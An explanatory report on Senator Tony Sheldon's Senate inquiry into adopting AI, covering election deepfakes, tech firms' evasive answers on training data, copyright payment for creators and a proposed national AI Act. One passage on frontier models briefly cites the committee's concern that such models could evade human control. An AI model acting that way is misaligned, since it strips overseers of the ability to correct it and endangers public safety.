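# Tony Sheldon and the Australian Senate inquiry into adopting artificial intelligence

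## Sheldon, the committee and its interim report on elections

Tony Sheldon (born 1961) is an Australian politician and former trade union leader who has been a Labor senator for New South Wales since July 2019. In 2024 he chaired the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. A select committee is temporary and looks into a single subject; it can recommend laws but cannot make them. Sheldon's committee published an interim report on elections in October 2024 and a final report that November. In the final report, it recommended a national AI law, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and protections for employees. The Australian Government replied on 1 April 2026.

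Sheldon became national secretary of the Transport Workers Union in 2006 and led its "Safe Rates" campaign, which argued that low pay was a root cause of deaths in trucking and that road safety law therefore had to address drivers' pay. Parliament accepted a version of this argument in the Road Safety Remuneration Act 2012. Before the AI inquiry, he also chaired the Senate Select Committee on Job Security, whose first interim report, in 2021, covered food delivery, ride-hailing and other work assigned through apps. He won a second six-year Senate term in 2025.

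### How the committee worked

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee's *Introduction and background* lists its seven terms of reference: trends in AI, its risks and harms, other countries' rules, beneficial uses, the growth of a responsible local industry, threats to democracy from generative AI, and effects on the environment. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. It was due to report by 19 September, but on 17 September the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that members could see how generative AI affected the United States election on 5 November.

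Labor held two of the committee's six seats. Sheldon had one, and the other belonged to Fatima Payman until 4 July 2024 and to Lisa Darmanin afterwards. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds held two seats for the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, which was then in opposition. David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair, and David Pocock, an independent from the Australian Capital Territory, held the sixth seat.

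The chair of a Senate committee presents a draft report and the members vote on it. Sheldon needed two votes from outside his party for a clear majority, or one plus the casting vote that the Senate usually gives the chair of a select committee. Members who are not satisfied with the report can attach their own text. A dissenting report rejects the committee's text (the majority report), while additional comments broadly accept it and ask for more.

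The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's final report, *Senate report on adopting AI* (2024), contains two errors. Its introduction dates the interim report to 10 October 2023, five months before the committee existed. Its membership list shows Reynolds as a Labor senator, which would give Labor half the committee, but she is a Liberal and signed her dissent as one.

### Deepfakes and the limits of electoral law

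A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they never did. Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the main chapter of the interim report, collects cases from recent elections. In January 2024 a robocall, probably in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden, urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. In Slovakia in 2023 a fake audio clip seemed to capture a party leader and a journalist discussing illicit election tactics. Deepfakes in Indonesia and India showed dead politicians praising a party or a son. These cases show that people will use the tools in campaigns, but not that the tools changed anyone's vote.

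Witnesses had worries beyond the fakes themselves. The lawyer Andrew Ray pointed out that many Australians vote early, so a fake that appears during early voting leaves its target almost no time to reply. The Department of Home Affairs expected foreign governments to run cheap influence campaigns in many languages at once. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation described a "liars dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once voters know that fakes are common.

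Australian law offered little protection against election deepfakes. Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, explained the two relevant sections of the Commonwealth Electoral Act to the senators. Section 321D requires electoral material to carry an authorisation identifying who is responsible for it, so a deepfake with the correct authorisation complies. Section 329 forbids material that is likely to mislead a voter about casting a vote, and the courts have read it narrowly. It could therefore cover a fake video that tells people to fill in the ballot paper wrongly, but it would not cover one of a party leader confessing to a crime. The leader would have to bring their own court case.

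Rogers, who ran the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), wanted more tools against false content about the voting process, such as where and how to vote. He did not want the job of judging whether political claims were true, in which he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality". The committee agreed with him, which left any future ban without an obvious enforcer.

Supporters of a ban pointed to South Korea, whose parliament in December 2023 prohibited making or sharing deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Officials found 388 breaches at the April 2024 election. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the committee that the scheme combined the law, a regulator with enough resources to enforce it, and close contact with social media companies to remove fakes quickly. Australia had none of the three for political deepfakes. The South Korean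 figure is limited as evidence because it counts only the fakes that officials caught.

### Five recommendations and three objections

Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) sets out five recommendations:

1. The government should put voluntary codes in place before the next election for watermarking and credentialling AI-generated content, that is, for embedding a signal that marks it as AI-made or attaching a record of its origin.
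2. It should review ways to regulate political deepfakes, including mandatory codes for developers and platforms and a ban during election periods, and legislate before the election of the 49th Parliament, due by 2028.
3. Any such law should fit with the planned AI guardrails, a bill against online misinformation and promised laws on truth in political advertising.
4. The guardrails should cover AI systems in electoral and political settings.
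5. The government should look at ways to improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians.

The first recommendation relied on voluntary codes, even though the committee was "unconvinced" that they would ultimately work and thought it nearly certain that the 2025 election would attract AI disinformation. The evidence also raised doubts about watermarks. The Tech Council of Australia supported them but warned that bad actors could forge them, and ordinary viewers cannot detect invisible ones. The committee chose voluntary codes because it saw too little time to draft a ban that properly protected satire and the freedom of political communication implied by the Constitution.

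The fourth recommendation depends on a government proposal of September 2024, which would make high-risk AI subject to ten legal duties on testing, transparency and accountability, called "mandatory guardrails". For elections, the committee borrowed the European Union's definition of high-risk AI, which covers systems *intended* to influence the outcome of a vote or how people cast it, but not tools that only help a party run its campaign office. General-purpose models, of which large language models such as those behind ChatGPT are the main example, can be put to many uses, including ones their developers did not intend. Someone could use an ordinary chatbot to write a fake speech, but the chatbot would probably fall outside the electoral category unless the law treated general-purpose models as high-risk in their own right, as the final report later proposed.

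In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds objected mainly to the third recommendation. They argued that telling truth from opinion is subjective, that a government body that tries it will end up censoring political opponents, and that voters and civil society should judge instead. They did not oppose watermarking codes or electoral guardrails in principle, but wanted to see how the American election went first. They would accept a review of deepfake law if it was not rushed.

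The argument has some force against laws on truth in general, though South Australia has had one for 40 years. Browne (2025) of the Australia Institute, a think tank, noted that Liberals voted with Labor and the Greens for the Australian Capital Territory's law. The argument is much weaker against laws on deepfakes, because whether a minister spoke the words in a video is a question of fact.

The other two objectors thought the committee was too slow. In *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, Shoebridge (2024) wanted a ban on AI-generated videos of candidates from the issue of the election writs until the day after the vote, with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings. The ban would have expired when the new Parliament began. He described it as covering "unauthorised" videos. This presumably means videos made without the candidate's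 consent, because he complained that a deepfake with a proper authorisation line is legal.

*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* went further and proposed banning any generative AI content in election material in 2025. Pocock wrote that Australia had held 47 federal elections without the technology and could hold one more. He called his proposal consistent with the South Korean approach, but it was broader than South Korea's ban on deepfakes because its wording would also cover a leaflet that a volunteer had drafted with a chatbot. He also wanted truth-in-advertising laws and to require political parties to disclose how they collect and use personal data, including whether it could be used to train AI models.

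Four of the six senators were unhappy with the interim report, but only the two Coalition members dissented. Shoebridge and Pocock attached additional comments, which is the form for members who accept a report but want it to go further. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* therefore slightly overstates the opposition when it says the report failed to win majority endorsement.

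### What happened afterwards

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence concluded in its final report that AI "appears not to have had a significant impact" on the American election, which gave the cautious side some support. Reports of deepfakes were relatively few, and the disinformation that stood out, including fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats, did not involve AI-generated content. The committee had three weeks between polling day and its deadline, so this was a first impression rather than a study. Despite this finding, the committee stood by all five of its interim recommendations.

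By then the government had its own bill, the short-lived *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), which it introduced on 18 November 2024. The bill would have prohibited people from authorising electoral matter, including deepfakes, that was inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. It would also have required a statement on material created or modified with digital technology, and set up an Electoral Communications Panel. But Brookes (2024), in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026*, reported that the ban would not start until 2026, so only the labelling rule could have applied in 2025. Labor and the Coalition voted down a committee inquiry into the bill.

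In his *Additional comments* on the final report, Pocock (2024) asked the government to bring the bill on with amendments that would ban AI in electoral matter before the election, and said it had not acted on the first two interim recommendations. The bill never got past the second-reading stage in the House of Representatives and lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 28 March 2025. The government had already abandoned the misinformation bill, conceding in a statement on the *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* that it had no path through the Senate. Two of the three reforms that the third recommendation was meant to complement had failed before Australians voted.

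Australians voted in May 2025 without either the ban or the label. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of officials from the electoral commission, law enforcement and government departments, judged that AI had not interfered with the delivery of the election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. The Australian Government (2026) response to the inquiry relies on this finding. The finding is reassuring, but the taskforce assessed only the running of the election and confidence in the count. A deepfake could mislead voters about a candidate's views without affecting either, and the law did not cover that case.

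Part 7 of the response, on elections, contains no new law. The government cited its 2024 bill as a step against electoral risks without mentioning that the bill had lapsed a year earlier. It also pointed to the AEC's expanded "Stop and Consider" campaign, which teaches voters to check what they read, and promised a National Media Literacy Strategy. Those two measures answer the fifth recommendation fairly well. The government had published a labelling guide for businesses in December 2025, seven months after the election that the voluntary codes were supposed to protect. It put off any change to electoral law until the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, which reviews each federal election, had finished its review of the 2025 election. The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026) reported in July that the committee had made 14 interim recommendations,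 mostly about conduct at polling places and campaign rules, and had left generative AI for a final report due in November.

Meanwhile, crossbenchers Zali Steggall, Kate Chaney and Pocock introduced their own Electoral Communications Bill in July 2025, and in November Pocock introduced a separate bill on deepfakes. A bill that Steggall reintroduced would make parties disclose AI-generated images, but she needs the government's support to pass it, according to The Daily Aus' *The push to make it illegal to lie in political ads*.

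In October 2026 a new Electoral Commissioner, Jeff Pope, appeared before another parliamentary inquiry into AI. Chaney asked him about a deepfake of the prime minister biting the head off a puppy. According to The Queenslander's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026), Pope answered that the AEC had no power to contain it, because the commission could act only on misleading content about the casting of a vote. Rogers had told Sheldon's committee much the same in May 2024. Pope suggested a compulsory label for deepfakes and warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported the following month with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* quoted an industry figure who welcomed the committee's support for giving people more control over their image, voice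 and likeness. None of the recommendations had become law by late November.

Sheldon's final report left elections to the interim report and made 13 recommendations on other subjects. The first three concern a national AI law and which systems it should treat as high-risk, and the fourth is to increase support for a local AI industry. Recommendations 5 to 7 are about people at work, and 8 to 10 are about creative work and copyright. Recommendations 11 and 12 deal with automated decision-making, the use of automated systems to make or guide decisions about people, and 13 deals with the growth of data centres and other AI infrastructure. Six of the 13 recommendations concern work or copyright, although the Senate's seven terms of reference for the committee mention neither by name.

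## Amazon, Meta and Google, and payment for creative work

Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, images and sound, and copy, or "scrape", much of it from the web. This material includes personal content, such as family photos, and copyrighted works, such as novels and songs. In 2024 Sheldon's committee, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, asked executives from Amazon, Google and Meta about both, first at hearings and then through questions on notice, which witnesses answer in writing afterwards. Their answers appear in the committee's final report and became part of the case for treating general-purpose models as high-risk.

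### The companies' answers

Matt Levey, Amazon's head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand, confirmed that the company had used a "limited number of voice recordings" from Alexa, its voice assistant, to train AI. He promised to tell senators later what proportion of recordings this was, but did not. In its written reply, Amazon referred them to its terms of use and privacy policy, and left most of their questions unanswered. When they asked whether it trained AI on material from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible, Amazon replied that it did not disclose specific sources. It also would not say whether it used copyrighted work without permission or payment, but added that, as a rightsholder, it took such concerns seriously.

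Google's one clear commitment came from Tulsee Doshi, its product director for responsible AI, who said it does not train on the data of Google Cloud and Workspace customers unless they opt in or give written permission. Her only comment on Gmail and Google Books was that Google's models learn from publicly available information on the web. The committee then sent Google a list of 28 products and services and asked which of them had supplied user data for AI training. Google repeated that it used only publicly available data and pointed to its privacy policy. Read literally, that reply rules out training on private emails but not on anything the public can see. Google declined to say whether it trained on the copyright works on YouTube.

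Meta confirmed that it had trained on Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, as long as users had set them to "public". It did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta said it excluded the accounts of under-18s, but did not say whether it used photos of children that adults had posted. It also would not confirm or deny using photos that people had posted before they turned 18. Senators asked Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of global privacy policy, whether someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to help train a technology more than a decade away. She said she could not speak to what people knew.

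On copyright, Meta replied that the volume of data made it impossible to know definitively whether a particular public item was protected. Meta meant this as a reason for not giving details, but it also amounts to an admission that the company cannot have obtained permission for all the copyrighted works, since it could not tell which ones they were.

In their defence, the companies said they trained on publicly available information, and that website owners could keep them out with robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Users had accepted privacy policies and could opt out of some uses of their data. Lucinda Longcroft, a government affairs director at Google, also defended training on copyright work. She argued that because copyright generally lasts for at least 70 years after an author's death, a model trained only on works out of copyright would have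 little information about recent events or about subjects such as LGBTQI rights.

These safeguards protect some people better than others. A newspaper can edit the robots.txt file on its own website, but that option doesn't help an author whose book has been pirated on someone else's site. Users can opt out only if they know the option exists. The committee cited a study that found the average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.

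Outside researchers had also found the companies secretive. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, covering how they build a model, what its properties are and how people use it. The committee cited the May 2024 edition, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Developers were most opaque about their training data. Those models are now out of date, but the problem persists. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had added new indicators and companies.

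### Sheldon's "pirates" statement

When the final report came out on 26 November 2024, AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* quoted Sheldon as saying, "These tech giants aren't pioneers, they're pirates". He accused them of "pillaging our culture, data and creativity" and leaving Australians "empty-handed", and compared their performance before the committee to a magic trick. This language was his own, and the committee's majority report referred to "theft" instead.

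The charge of evasion is well supported, and senators who disagreed with Sheldon about regulation agreed with it. In their dissent, McGrath and Reynolds complained of "very unclear responses", and Pocock wrote of the "disdain" with which multinational technology companies treat governments. The committee also pointed out that Doshi had justified Google's secrecy about training data as necessary to protect intellectual property. Google was meanwhile using other people's intellectual property without permission.

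The evidence for the charge of pillaging varies by company. Google defended training on copyrighted work, Meta did not deny doing it, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. The committee noted a former Amazon executive's allegation that the company had told its language model teams to ignore copyright law, but an allegation made in a dispute with a former employer is weak evidence. "Empty-handed" is an exaggeration, because Australians, including some artists, use these products. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), a union, told the committee that 22 per cent of its members already used AI in their work.

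### What creative workers told the committee

The Australian Copyright Council, whose 24 affiliates represent more than a million creative workers, told the committee that licence fees and royalties are among the main ways those workers earn money. In a survey of Australian Writers' Guild members, 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to harm their livelihoods. In a separate survey, 82 per cent of music creators said it might stop them making a living from their work. Both surveys measured expectations rather than lost income, and they came from organisations that campaign on the issue. Results from Creative Australia, the government's arts body, were more mixed, with 43 per cent of composers and 29 per cent of writers saying they thought AI would increase their own opportunities to earn.

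The Australian Association of Voice Actors told the inquiry that companies were feeding actors' recordings into AI systems to clone their voices. The Australian Society of Authors expected cheap AI-generated books to push down the price of books written by people. The National Association for the Visual Arts warned that AI would make it faster and easier to produce fake Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art, which already harms First Nations artists.

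Witnesses disagreed about whether Australia should relax its copyright law for AI. The Copyright Advisory Group, which represents schools and TAFEs (public vocational colleges), argued that the law was much stricter than America's and held back the development and use of AI. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services said that strict rules could leave Australian culture out of AI models. The Copyright Agency, which licenses works for their owners, replied that developers could already use a vast range of material lawfully, including under licence.

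The committee called the companies' argument about Australian culture "farcical", because they were investing billions for profit and could license the work. Foster may well be right that a model needs Australian material to represent Australia, but this does not show that the material should be free. Amazon declined to say whether its concern for Australian culture extended to paying Australian creators. The committee was less fair when it wrote that those who wanted an exemption were predominantly AI developers and production companies "who stand to profit", since the group it had quoted at most length on that side represented public education.

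### Recommendations 8 to 10

In recommendation 8, the committee asked the government to keep consulting creators on "appropriate solutions to the unprecedented theft of their work". The consultation would run through the Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG), which the Attorney-General's Department set up in December 2023. Under recommendation 9, developers would have to disclose the copyright works in their training data, and license and pay for them. In recommendation 10, the committee called for urgent consultation on a way to pay creators when companies sell AI-generated material that draws on their work.

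Recommendations 9 and 10 both involve paying creators, but for different things. If a developer had copied a novelist's thriller into its training data, recommendation 9 would require the developer to disclose that it had used the book, get a licence and pay her a fee. She would earn the fee even if nobody ever asked the model for a thriller. Under recommendation 10, if a publisher later used the model to write a new thriller and sold it, she might receive a share of the income, much as a songwriter earns royalties.

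Existing law would help her more with the licence fee than with the royalty. Copying a whole book normally requires the owner's permission. But an AI-generated thriller infringes her copyright only if it reproduces a substantial part of her book, and imitating her style is not enough. Recommendation 10 would probably therefore require a new legal right. Someone would also have to decide how much one book among millions had contributed to a particular output. The committee offered no method for this and said only that the question needed further investigation.

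The Coalition agreed with this part of the report more than with most of it. McGrath and Reynolds supported recommendation 10 outright. They opposed any breach of the Copyright Act by technology companies, "intentional or unintentional", and called on developers to be open about the copyright works they use. But they did not endorse the legal duty in recommendation 9, and asking for openness would probably achieve little with companies that had just declined to answer a Senate committee.

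Shoebridge, for the Greens, thought the committee had missed the problem of unfair contracts. Witnesses had described companies treating old contracts, some of them signed before generative AI existed, as permission to clone a voice or train a model on someone's work. His second recommendation was regulatory guidance to stop this. The addition is useful because a licensing duty alone would not help a voice actor whose employer claims she signed her rights away years ago, though guidance is a weak remedy against a signed contract.

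In his fourth recommendation, Pocock called for the government to legislate urgently to strengthen the prohibitions on copyright infringement and clarify how the law applies to generative AI. He also wanted funding for enforcement and for a national copyright register. A register could help developers find out whom to pay, although Australian creators do not have to register their work to own the copyright in it.

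### Whether it was theft

The committee was less certain about the law than the word "theft" in recommendation 8 suggests. Just before the recommendation, it wrote that if the practice "is not already unlawful, then it should be". Elsewhere it thought that training on copyright works without permission was "likely" to breach Australian law.

In criminal law, theft usually means taking property intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. After an AI developer copies a novelist's book, she still has the book and her copyright. If the copying broke the law, it was copyright infringement, which owners normally pursue through the civil courts. The word "theft" still works as a moral description of taking something valuable without asking or paying.

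If the copying took place in Australia, the case for infringement is strong. Australia has no general "fair use" defence like the American one that AI developers rely on, but it allows "fair dealing" for particular purposes, including research or study, criticism or review, and parody or satire. The Australian Copyright Council thought scraping was unlikely to qualify, because developers use the material to build something that competes with the original works.

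The Copyright Act covers only copying that someone does or authorises in Australia. If a company downloaded the novelist's book in the United States and trained its model there, whether the copying was legal would generally depend on American law. Meta was already facing several American lawsuits over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, including up to 18,000 Australian works. Australian law would not apply to training done in the United States, but it would still apply if a chatbot reproduced a substantial part of her book for a user in Sydney.

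The committee did not settle this question, although recommendation 9 depends on it. Recommendation 8 covers companies "operating within Australia", which describes where they do business, not where they copy books. To cover models trained overseas, a disclosure and licensing duty would probably have to be a condition of offering an AI product to Australians.

### Copyright policy since the inquiry

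In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, raised the opposite approach of letting developers copy protected works to train AI without permission. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* summarises the report's three options: keep the current policy, make licensing easier, or create a fair dealing exception for text and data mining, which would allow such copying.

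The government ruled out the exception on 26 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025) reported that CAIRG would instead discuss a paid collective licensing scheme, under which an organisation could license many creators' works at once. According to the law firm Mallesons, the alternative was to keep licensing voluntary. The group would also consider how copyright applies to material made with AI, and a small claims forum.

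The Australian Government repeated this position in its April 2026 response to the inquiry and said it was considering the group's feedback. That satisfied recommendation 8, which asked only for consultation. The response made some progress on the licensing part of recommendation 9, but the government did not commit to making developers disclose their training data. Without disclosure, the novelist may never find out that she has a claim to bring to a small claims forum. The response lists the Greens' recommendation on contracts among those it addresses, but does not discuss contracts. The small claims idea partly met Pocock's call for better enforcement, but the government did not mention a register.

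Meanwhile, the AI companies were pressing for a different deal. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported in July that they had proposed a fund for creative workers, and that Anthropic wanted to be able to train its models legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange.

A week later, on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to reject such a deal in a speech announcing national AI standards. He said companies should not train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control over the price, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). "Anything less, is theft", he added. Sheldon's committee had also used the word "theft" 20 months earlier. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, pointed out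 that Albanese did not explain how creators would set a price.

In *No free pass for AI*, the law firm Hamilton Locke listed three models under consultation. Under voluntary licensing, the novelist could refuse any offer. Under collective licensing, an organisation would negotiate for many authors. A statutory licence would generally let developers use her book without asking, as long as they paid under rules set by law. Only the voluntary model clearly gives her the control over price that Albanese promised.

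On 15 September, Pocock tabled confidential government consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options. In one, an AI company that had signed financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. In the other, the company would sign deals with rights organisations, and those deals would also cover non-member creators in the same industry. In both, creators who wanted to keep their work out of AI training would have to "digitally protect" it.

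Under the option based on rights companies, a developer that signed enough deals with large firms might be able to use the novelist's book without paying her. Under the other option, an organisation she had never joined could license the book on her behalf. It is also hard to see how she could digitally protect a paperback, or copies that other people have already put online.

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description is largely fair, because developers could copy the work of anyone who had not opted out. The main difference from a plain exception is that developers would have to pay someone before copying. Labor said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

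The government wants AI companies to invest in Australia, which gives the companies bargaining power. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models in Australia while the copyright barriers remain. Anthropic has signed a data centre deal in Queensland but is expected to run its Claude models there without training them unless the law changes. If Australia's copyright rules apply only to training in Australia, a developer that dislikes the price of using creative work can train elsewhere and still sell its chatbot to Australians.

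Rightsholders overseas joined the opposition in a letter to Albanese on 19 October. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected to reported plans for a "safe harbor", which would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or made a set number of deals. They argued that it would destroy "fast-developing voluntary AI licensing markets". The music licensing body APRA AMCOS, which is on the same side, had told the new parliamentary inquiry into AI that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. If that is right, Australia has little voluntary licensing for a safe harbor to destroy, and Industry Minister Tim Ayres had reason to call the situation a "stalemate". That alone would not justify letting developers train on creators' work unless they opt out.

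In a letter of 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) added that the proposals would breach Australia's treaty obligations, and noted that the government had not yet released draft legislation. Later that month APRA launched the "Not theirs to take" campaign, with support from the Australian Society of Authors and The Guardian, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). The government plans to introduce its legislation in early 2027.

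## The proposed AI law and general-purpose models as high-risk

Recommendations 1 to 3 of the final report are about making organisations test their AI, explain it and take responsibility for what it does. The committee wanted a national AI law to impose these duties, and it took most of the law's design from a government paper published two months earlier.

### Ten guardrails and three legal routes

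In 2023 the government consulted on whether Australian law was adequate for AI, and received 510 submissions. According to Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the final report, the government concluded in January 2024 that many uses of AI needed no new rules, but that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm before it happened, especially from high-risk uses and the most advanced models.

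Ed Husic, then the industry minister, followed this in September 2024 with a proposals paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Organisations that developed high-risk AI or put it to use would have to:

1. Set up and publish a process for complying with the rules, with clear responsibility for it.
2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data.
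4. Test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use.
5. Make sure people can oversee the system and step in.
6. Tell people when AI is making decisions about them, talking to them or generating what they see.
7. Give people affected by AI a way to challenge its use or results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance.
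10. Assess and certify that the system complies.

The paper described two kinds of high-risk AI. The first was specific uses of AI, which regulators would judge against principles such as how badly a use could affect someone's rights, safety or legal position. A bank's system for deciding who gets a loan would probably qualify. The second was general-purpose models, which would be high-risk because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. The government asked whether the guardrails should apply to all such models or only to the most capable, which it might identify by the computing power used to train them.

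It also offered three ways to make the guardrails legally binding. Under Option 1, Parliament would add them to existing rules one area at a time, such as lending, medicine and insurance. Under Option 2, a framework law would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, and amendments to other laws would let existing regulators enforce them. Under Option 3, Parliament would pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

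### Why the committee chose one Act

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommends "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" in line with Option 3 (Recommendation 1). The government had already found gaps in existing law. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects women more often than men. Discrimination law already forbids this, but a rejected applicant has to suspect it and prove it. If nobody can trace how the system reached its decision, she may never find out. The guardrails would require the bank to test for the problem before she applied.

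This is a good argument for guardrails, but it doesn't show which option is best, since all three would impose them. The main advantage of Option 3, a single Act, is that it could cover both the businesses that use AI and the companies that develop it, with one definition of high-risk AI. Australia has regulators for banks and medical devices, but none whose job is to oversee the companies that train large language models. Amending the law on lending, for example, would put duties on a bank but could leave out the overseas developer whose model it uses.

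The committee conceded that an Act would duplicate some existing rules. A bank, for example, would probably have to satisfy both its financial regulator and the AI law. Parliament could reduce the overlap by treating compliance with an equivalent rule as compliance with the Act. It would then have to decide which rules were equivalent, which is much of the work Option 1 would involve.

In Recommendation 2, the committee wanted high-risk uses to be defined by principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of named uses. Principles can cover a use nobody has thought of yet, but a business may need a lawyer to work out whether they apply to it. A list is easier to check but goes out of date. With both, a bank could find "credit decisions" on the list, while a company with a new and dangerous product could not avoid the rules merely because the list left it out.

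### A model on a list of uses

Recommendation 3 would explicitly include general-purpose AI models on that list. Sheldon gave ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini as examples, according to Startup Daily's 2024 article on the recommendations.

The proposals paper had distinguished general-purpose models from high-risk uses of AI. By including these models in a list of high-risk uses, the committee left it unclear who would have duties under the proposed law.

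Suppose a small hardware shop in Ballarat pays an American company to use its large model for a website chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and returns. Without recommendation 3, this use would be low-risk and would not require the shop or the American company to follow the guardrails. The shop would still be liable under consumer law if the chatbot misled a customer about refunds.

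Under recommendation 3, the American company would have to test its model, keep records and tell the shop about the model's limits. That would help the shop, which cannot inspect the model itself. But if the law treated every use of a general-purpose model as high-risk, the shop would also need a risk management process, its own records and a certificate of compliance, even for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The committee presumably did not want this, but its wording allows it, so the bill's drafters would have to rule it out. If the shop later let the chatbot decide which customers could buy on credit, that use would probably be high-risk under the principles even without recommendation 3.

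The remedy also doesn't fit the committee's reasons for recommending it very well. The committee was mainly concerned about developers' secrecy, their market power, and their use of copyright works and private data. Its chapter on regulation has ten paragraphs on how Meta, Amazon and Google handle data and only four on frontier models and catastrophic risk. The guardrails would reduce secrecy, because developers would have to document their data and share information with businesses that use their models. They would not require developers to pay writers for using their work. Privacy law is a more direct way to control what companies do with personal data. The cost of complying could even add to the market power of the largest companies, which can afford it more easily than a new competitor.

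Catastrophic risk is a better argument for treating general-purpose models as high-risk. The committee described frontier models as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety, for example by helping someone design chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software or evading human control. In November 2023 Australia was one of 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from capabilities that are poorly understood and hard to predict. Testing and monitoring respond directly to this danger, and the developer is usually in the best position to do them, since the shop in Ballarat can't find out whether the model behind its chatbot could help make a weapon.

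However, this argument is about the most capable models. Recommendation 3 would also cover a small language model that a university has trained to summarise court judgments, and the argument gives little reason to put the same duties on that model.

The European Union avoids the problem by having separate rules for general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, their developers must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been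 able to enforce them since August 2026.

Under the European rules, the Ballarat shop's chatbot would not become high-risk just because it ran on a general-purpose model. The rules also address more of the committee's concerns, since the published summary is meant to reduce secrecy and the copyright policy is meant to protect copyright. Recommending separate rules for models, with extra duties for the most capable, would have been better than adding all general-purpose models to a list of high-risk uses.

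### Too much law, or too slow

Industry groups objected mainly to the burden of new regulation. The Financial Services Council did not want more red tape where an industry already had its own rules. The Governance Institute of Australia pointed to the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and consumer law, and asked the government to review how well they worked for AI. DIGI, which represents large technology companies, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing law before writing new laws. But the Australian Information Industry Association supported regulation in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as long as the rules could keep up with the technology and encouraged innovation.

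The usual reply is that the guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI and leave everything else "largely unimpeded", in the government's words. That is a fair answer for recommendations 1 and 2 but a weaker one for recommendation 3, because so many ordinary, low-risk products run on general-purpose models.

Witnesses also warned against adopting rules that differ from those of other countries. Deloitte told the committee that compatible rules make it easier for companies to operate across borders. The Australian Institute of Company Directors cited the Productivity Commission's advice that Australia should not adopt stricter rules than those overseas. These concerns are a reason to copy the European approach to models, or at least to accept tests that a developer has already done for another regulator.

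In their dissent, McGrath and Reynolds adopted the industry groups' position. They did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act but called it a "last resort", to fill only the gaps that amending existing laws could not. They also thought the list in recommendation 2 would be redundant if the principles were robust enough, and applied the same reasoning to recommendation 3.

In their argument about the list, the senators missed its purpose, which is to save businesses from having to interpret the principles. Principles written for uses of AI also would not automatically cover a model, since its developer may not know what customers will do with it. The senators' complaint that the committee had not explained recommendation 2 in much detail was more convincing.

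They also accused the government of doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since it had admitted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI. In that time, the government had published the proposals paper but had not introduced a bill. But they wanted the government to try amending every other law before it turned to an AI Act, which would probably delay the Act even longer.

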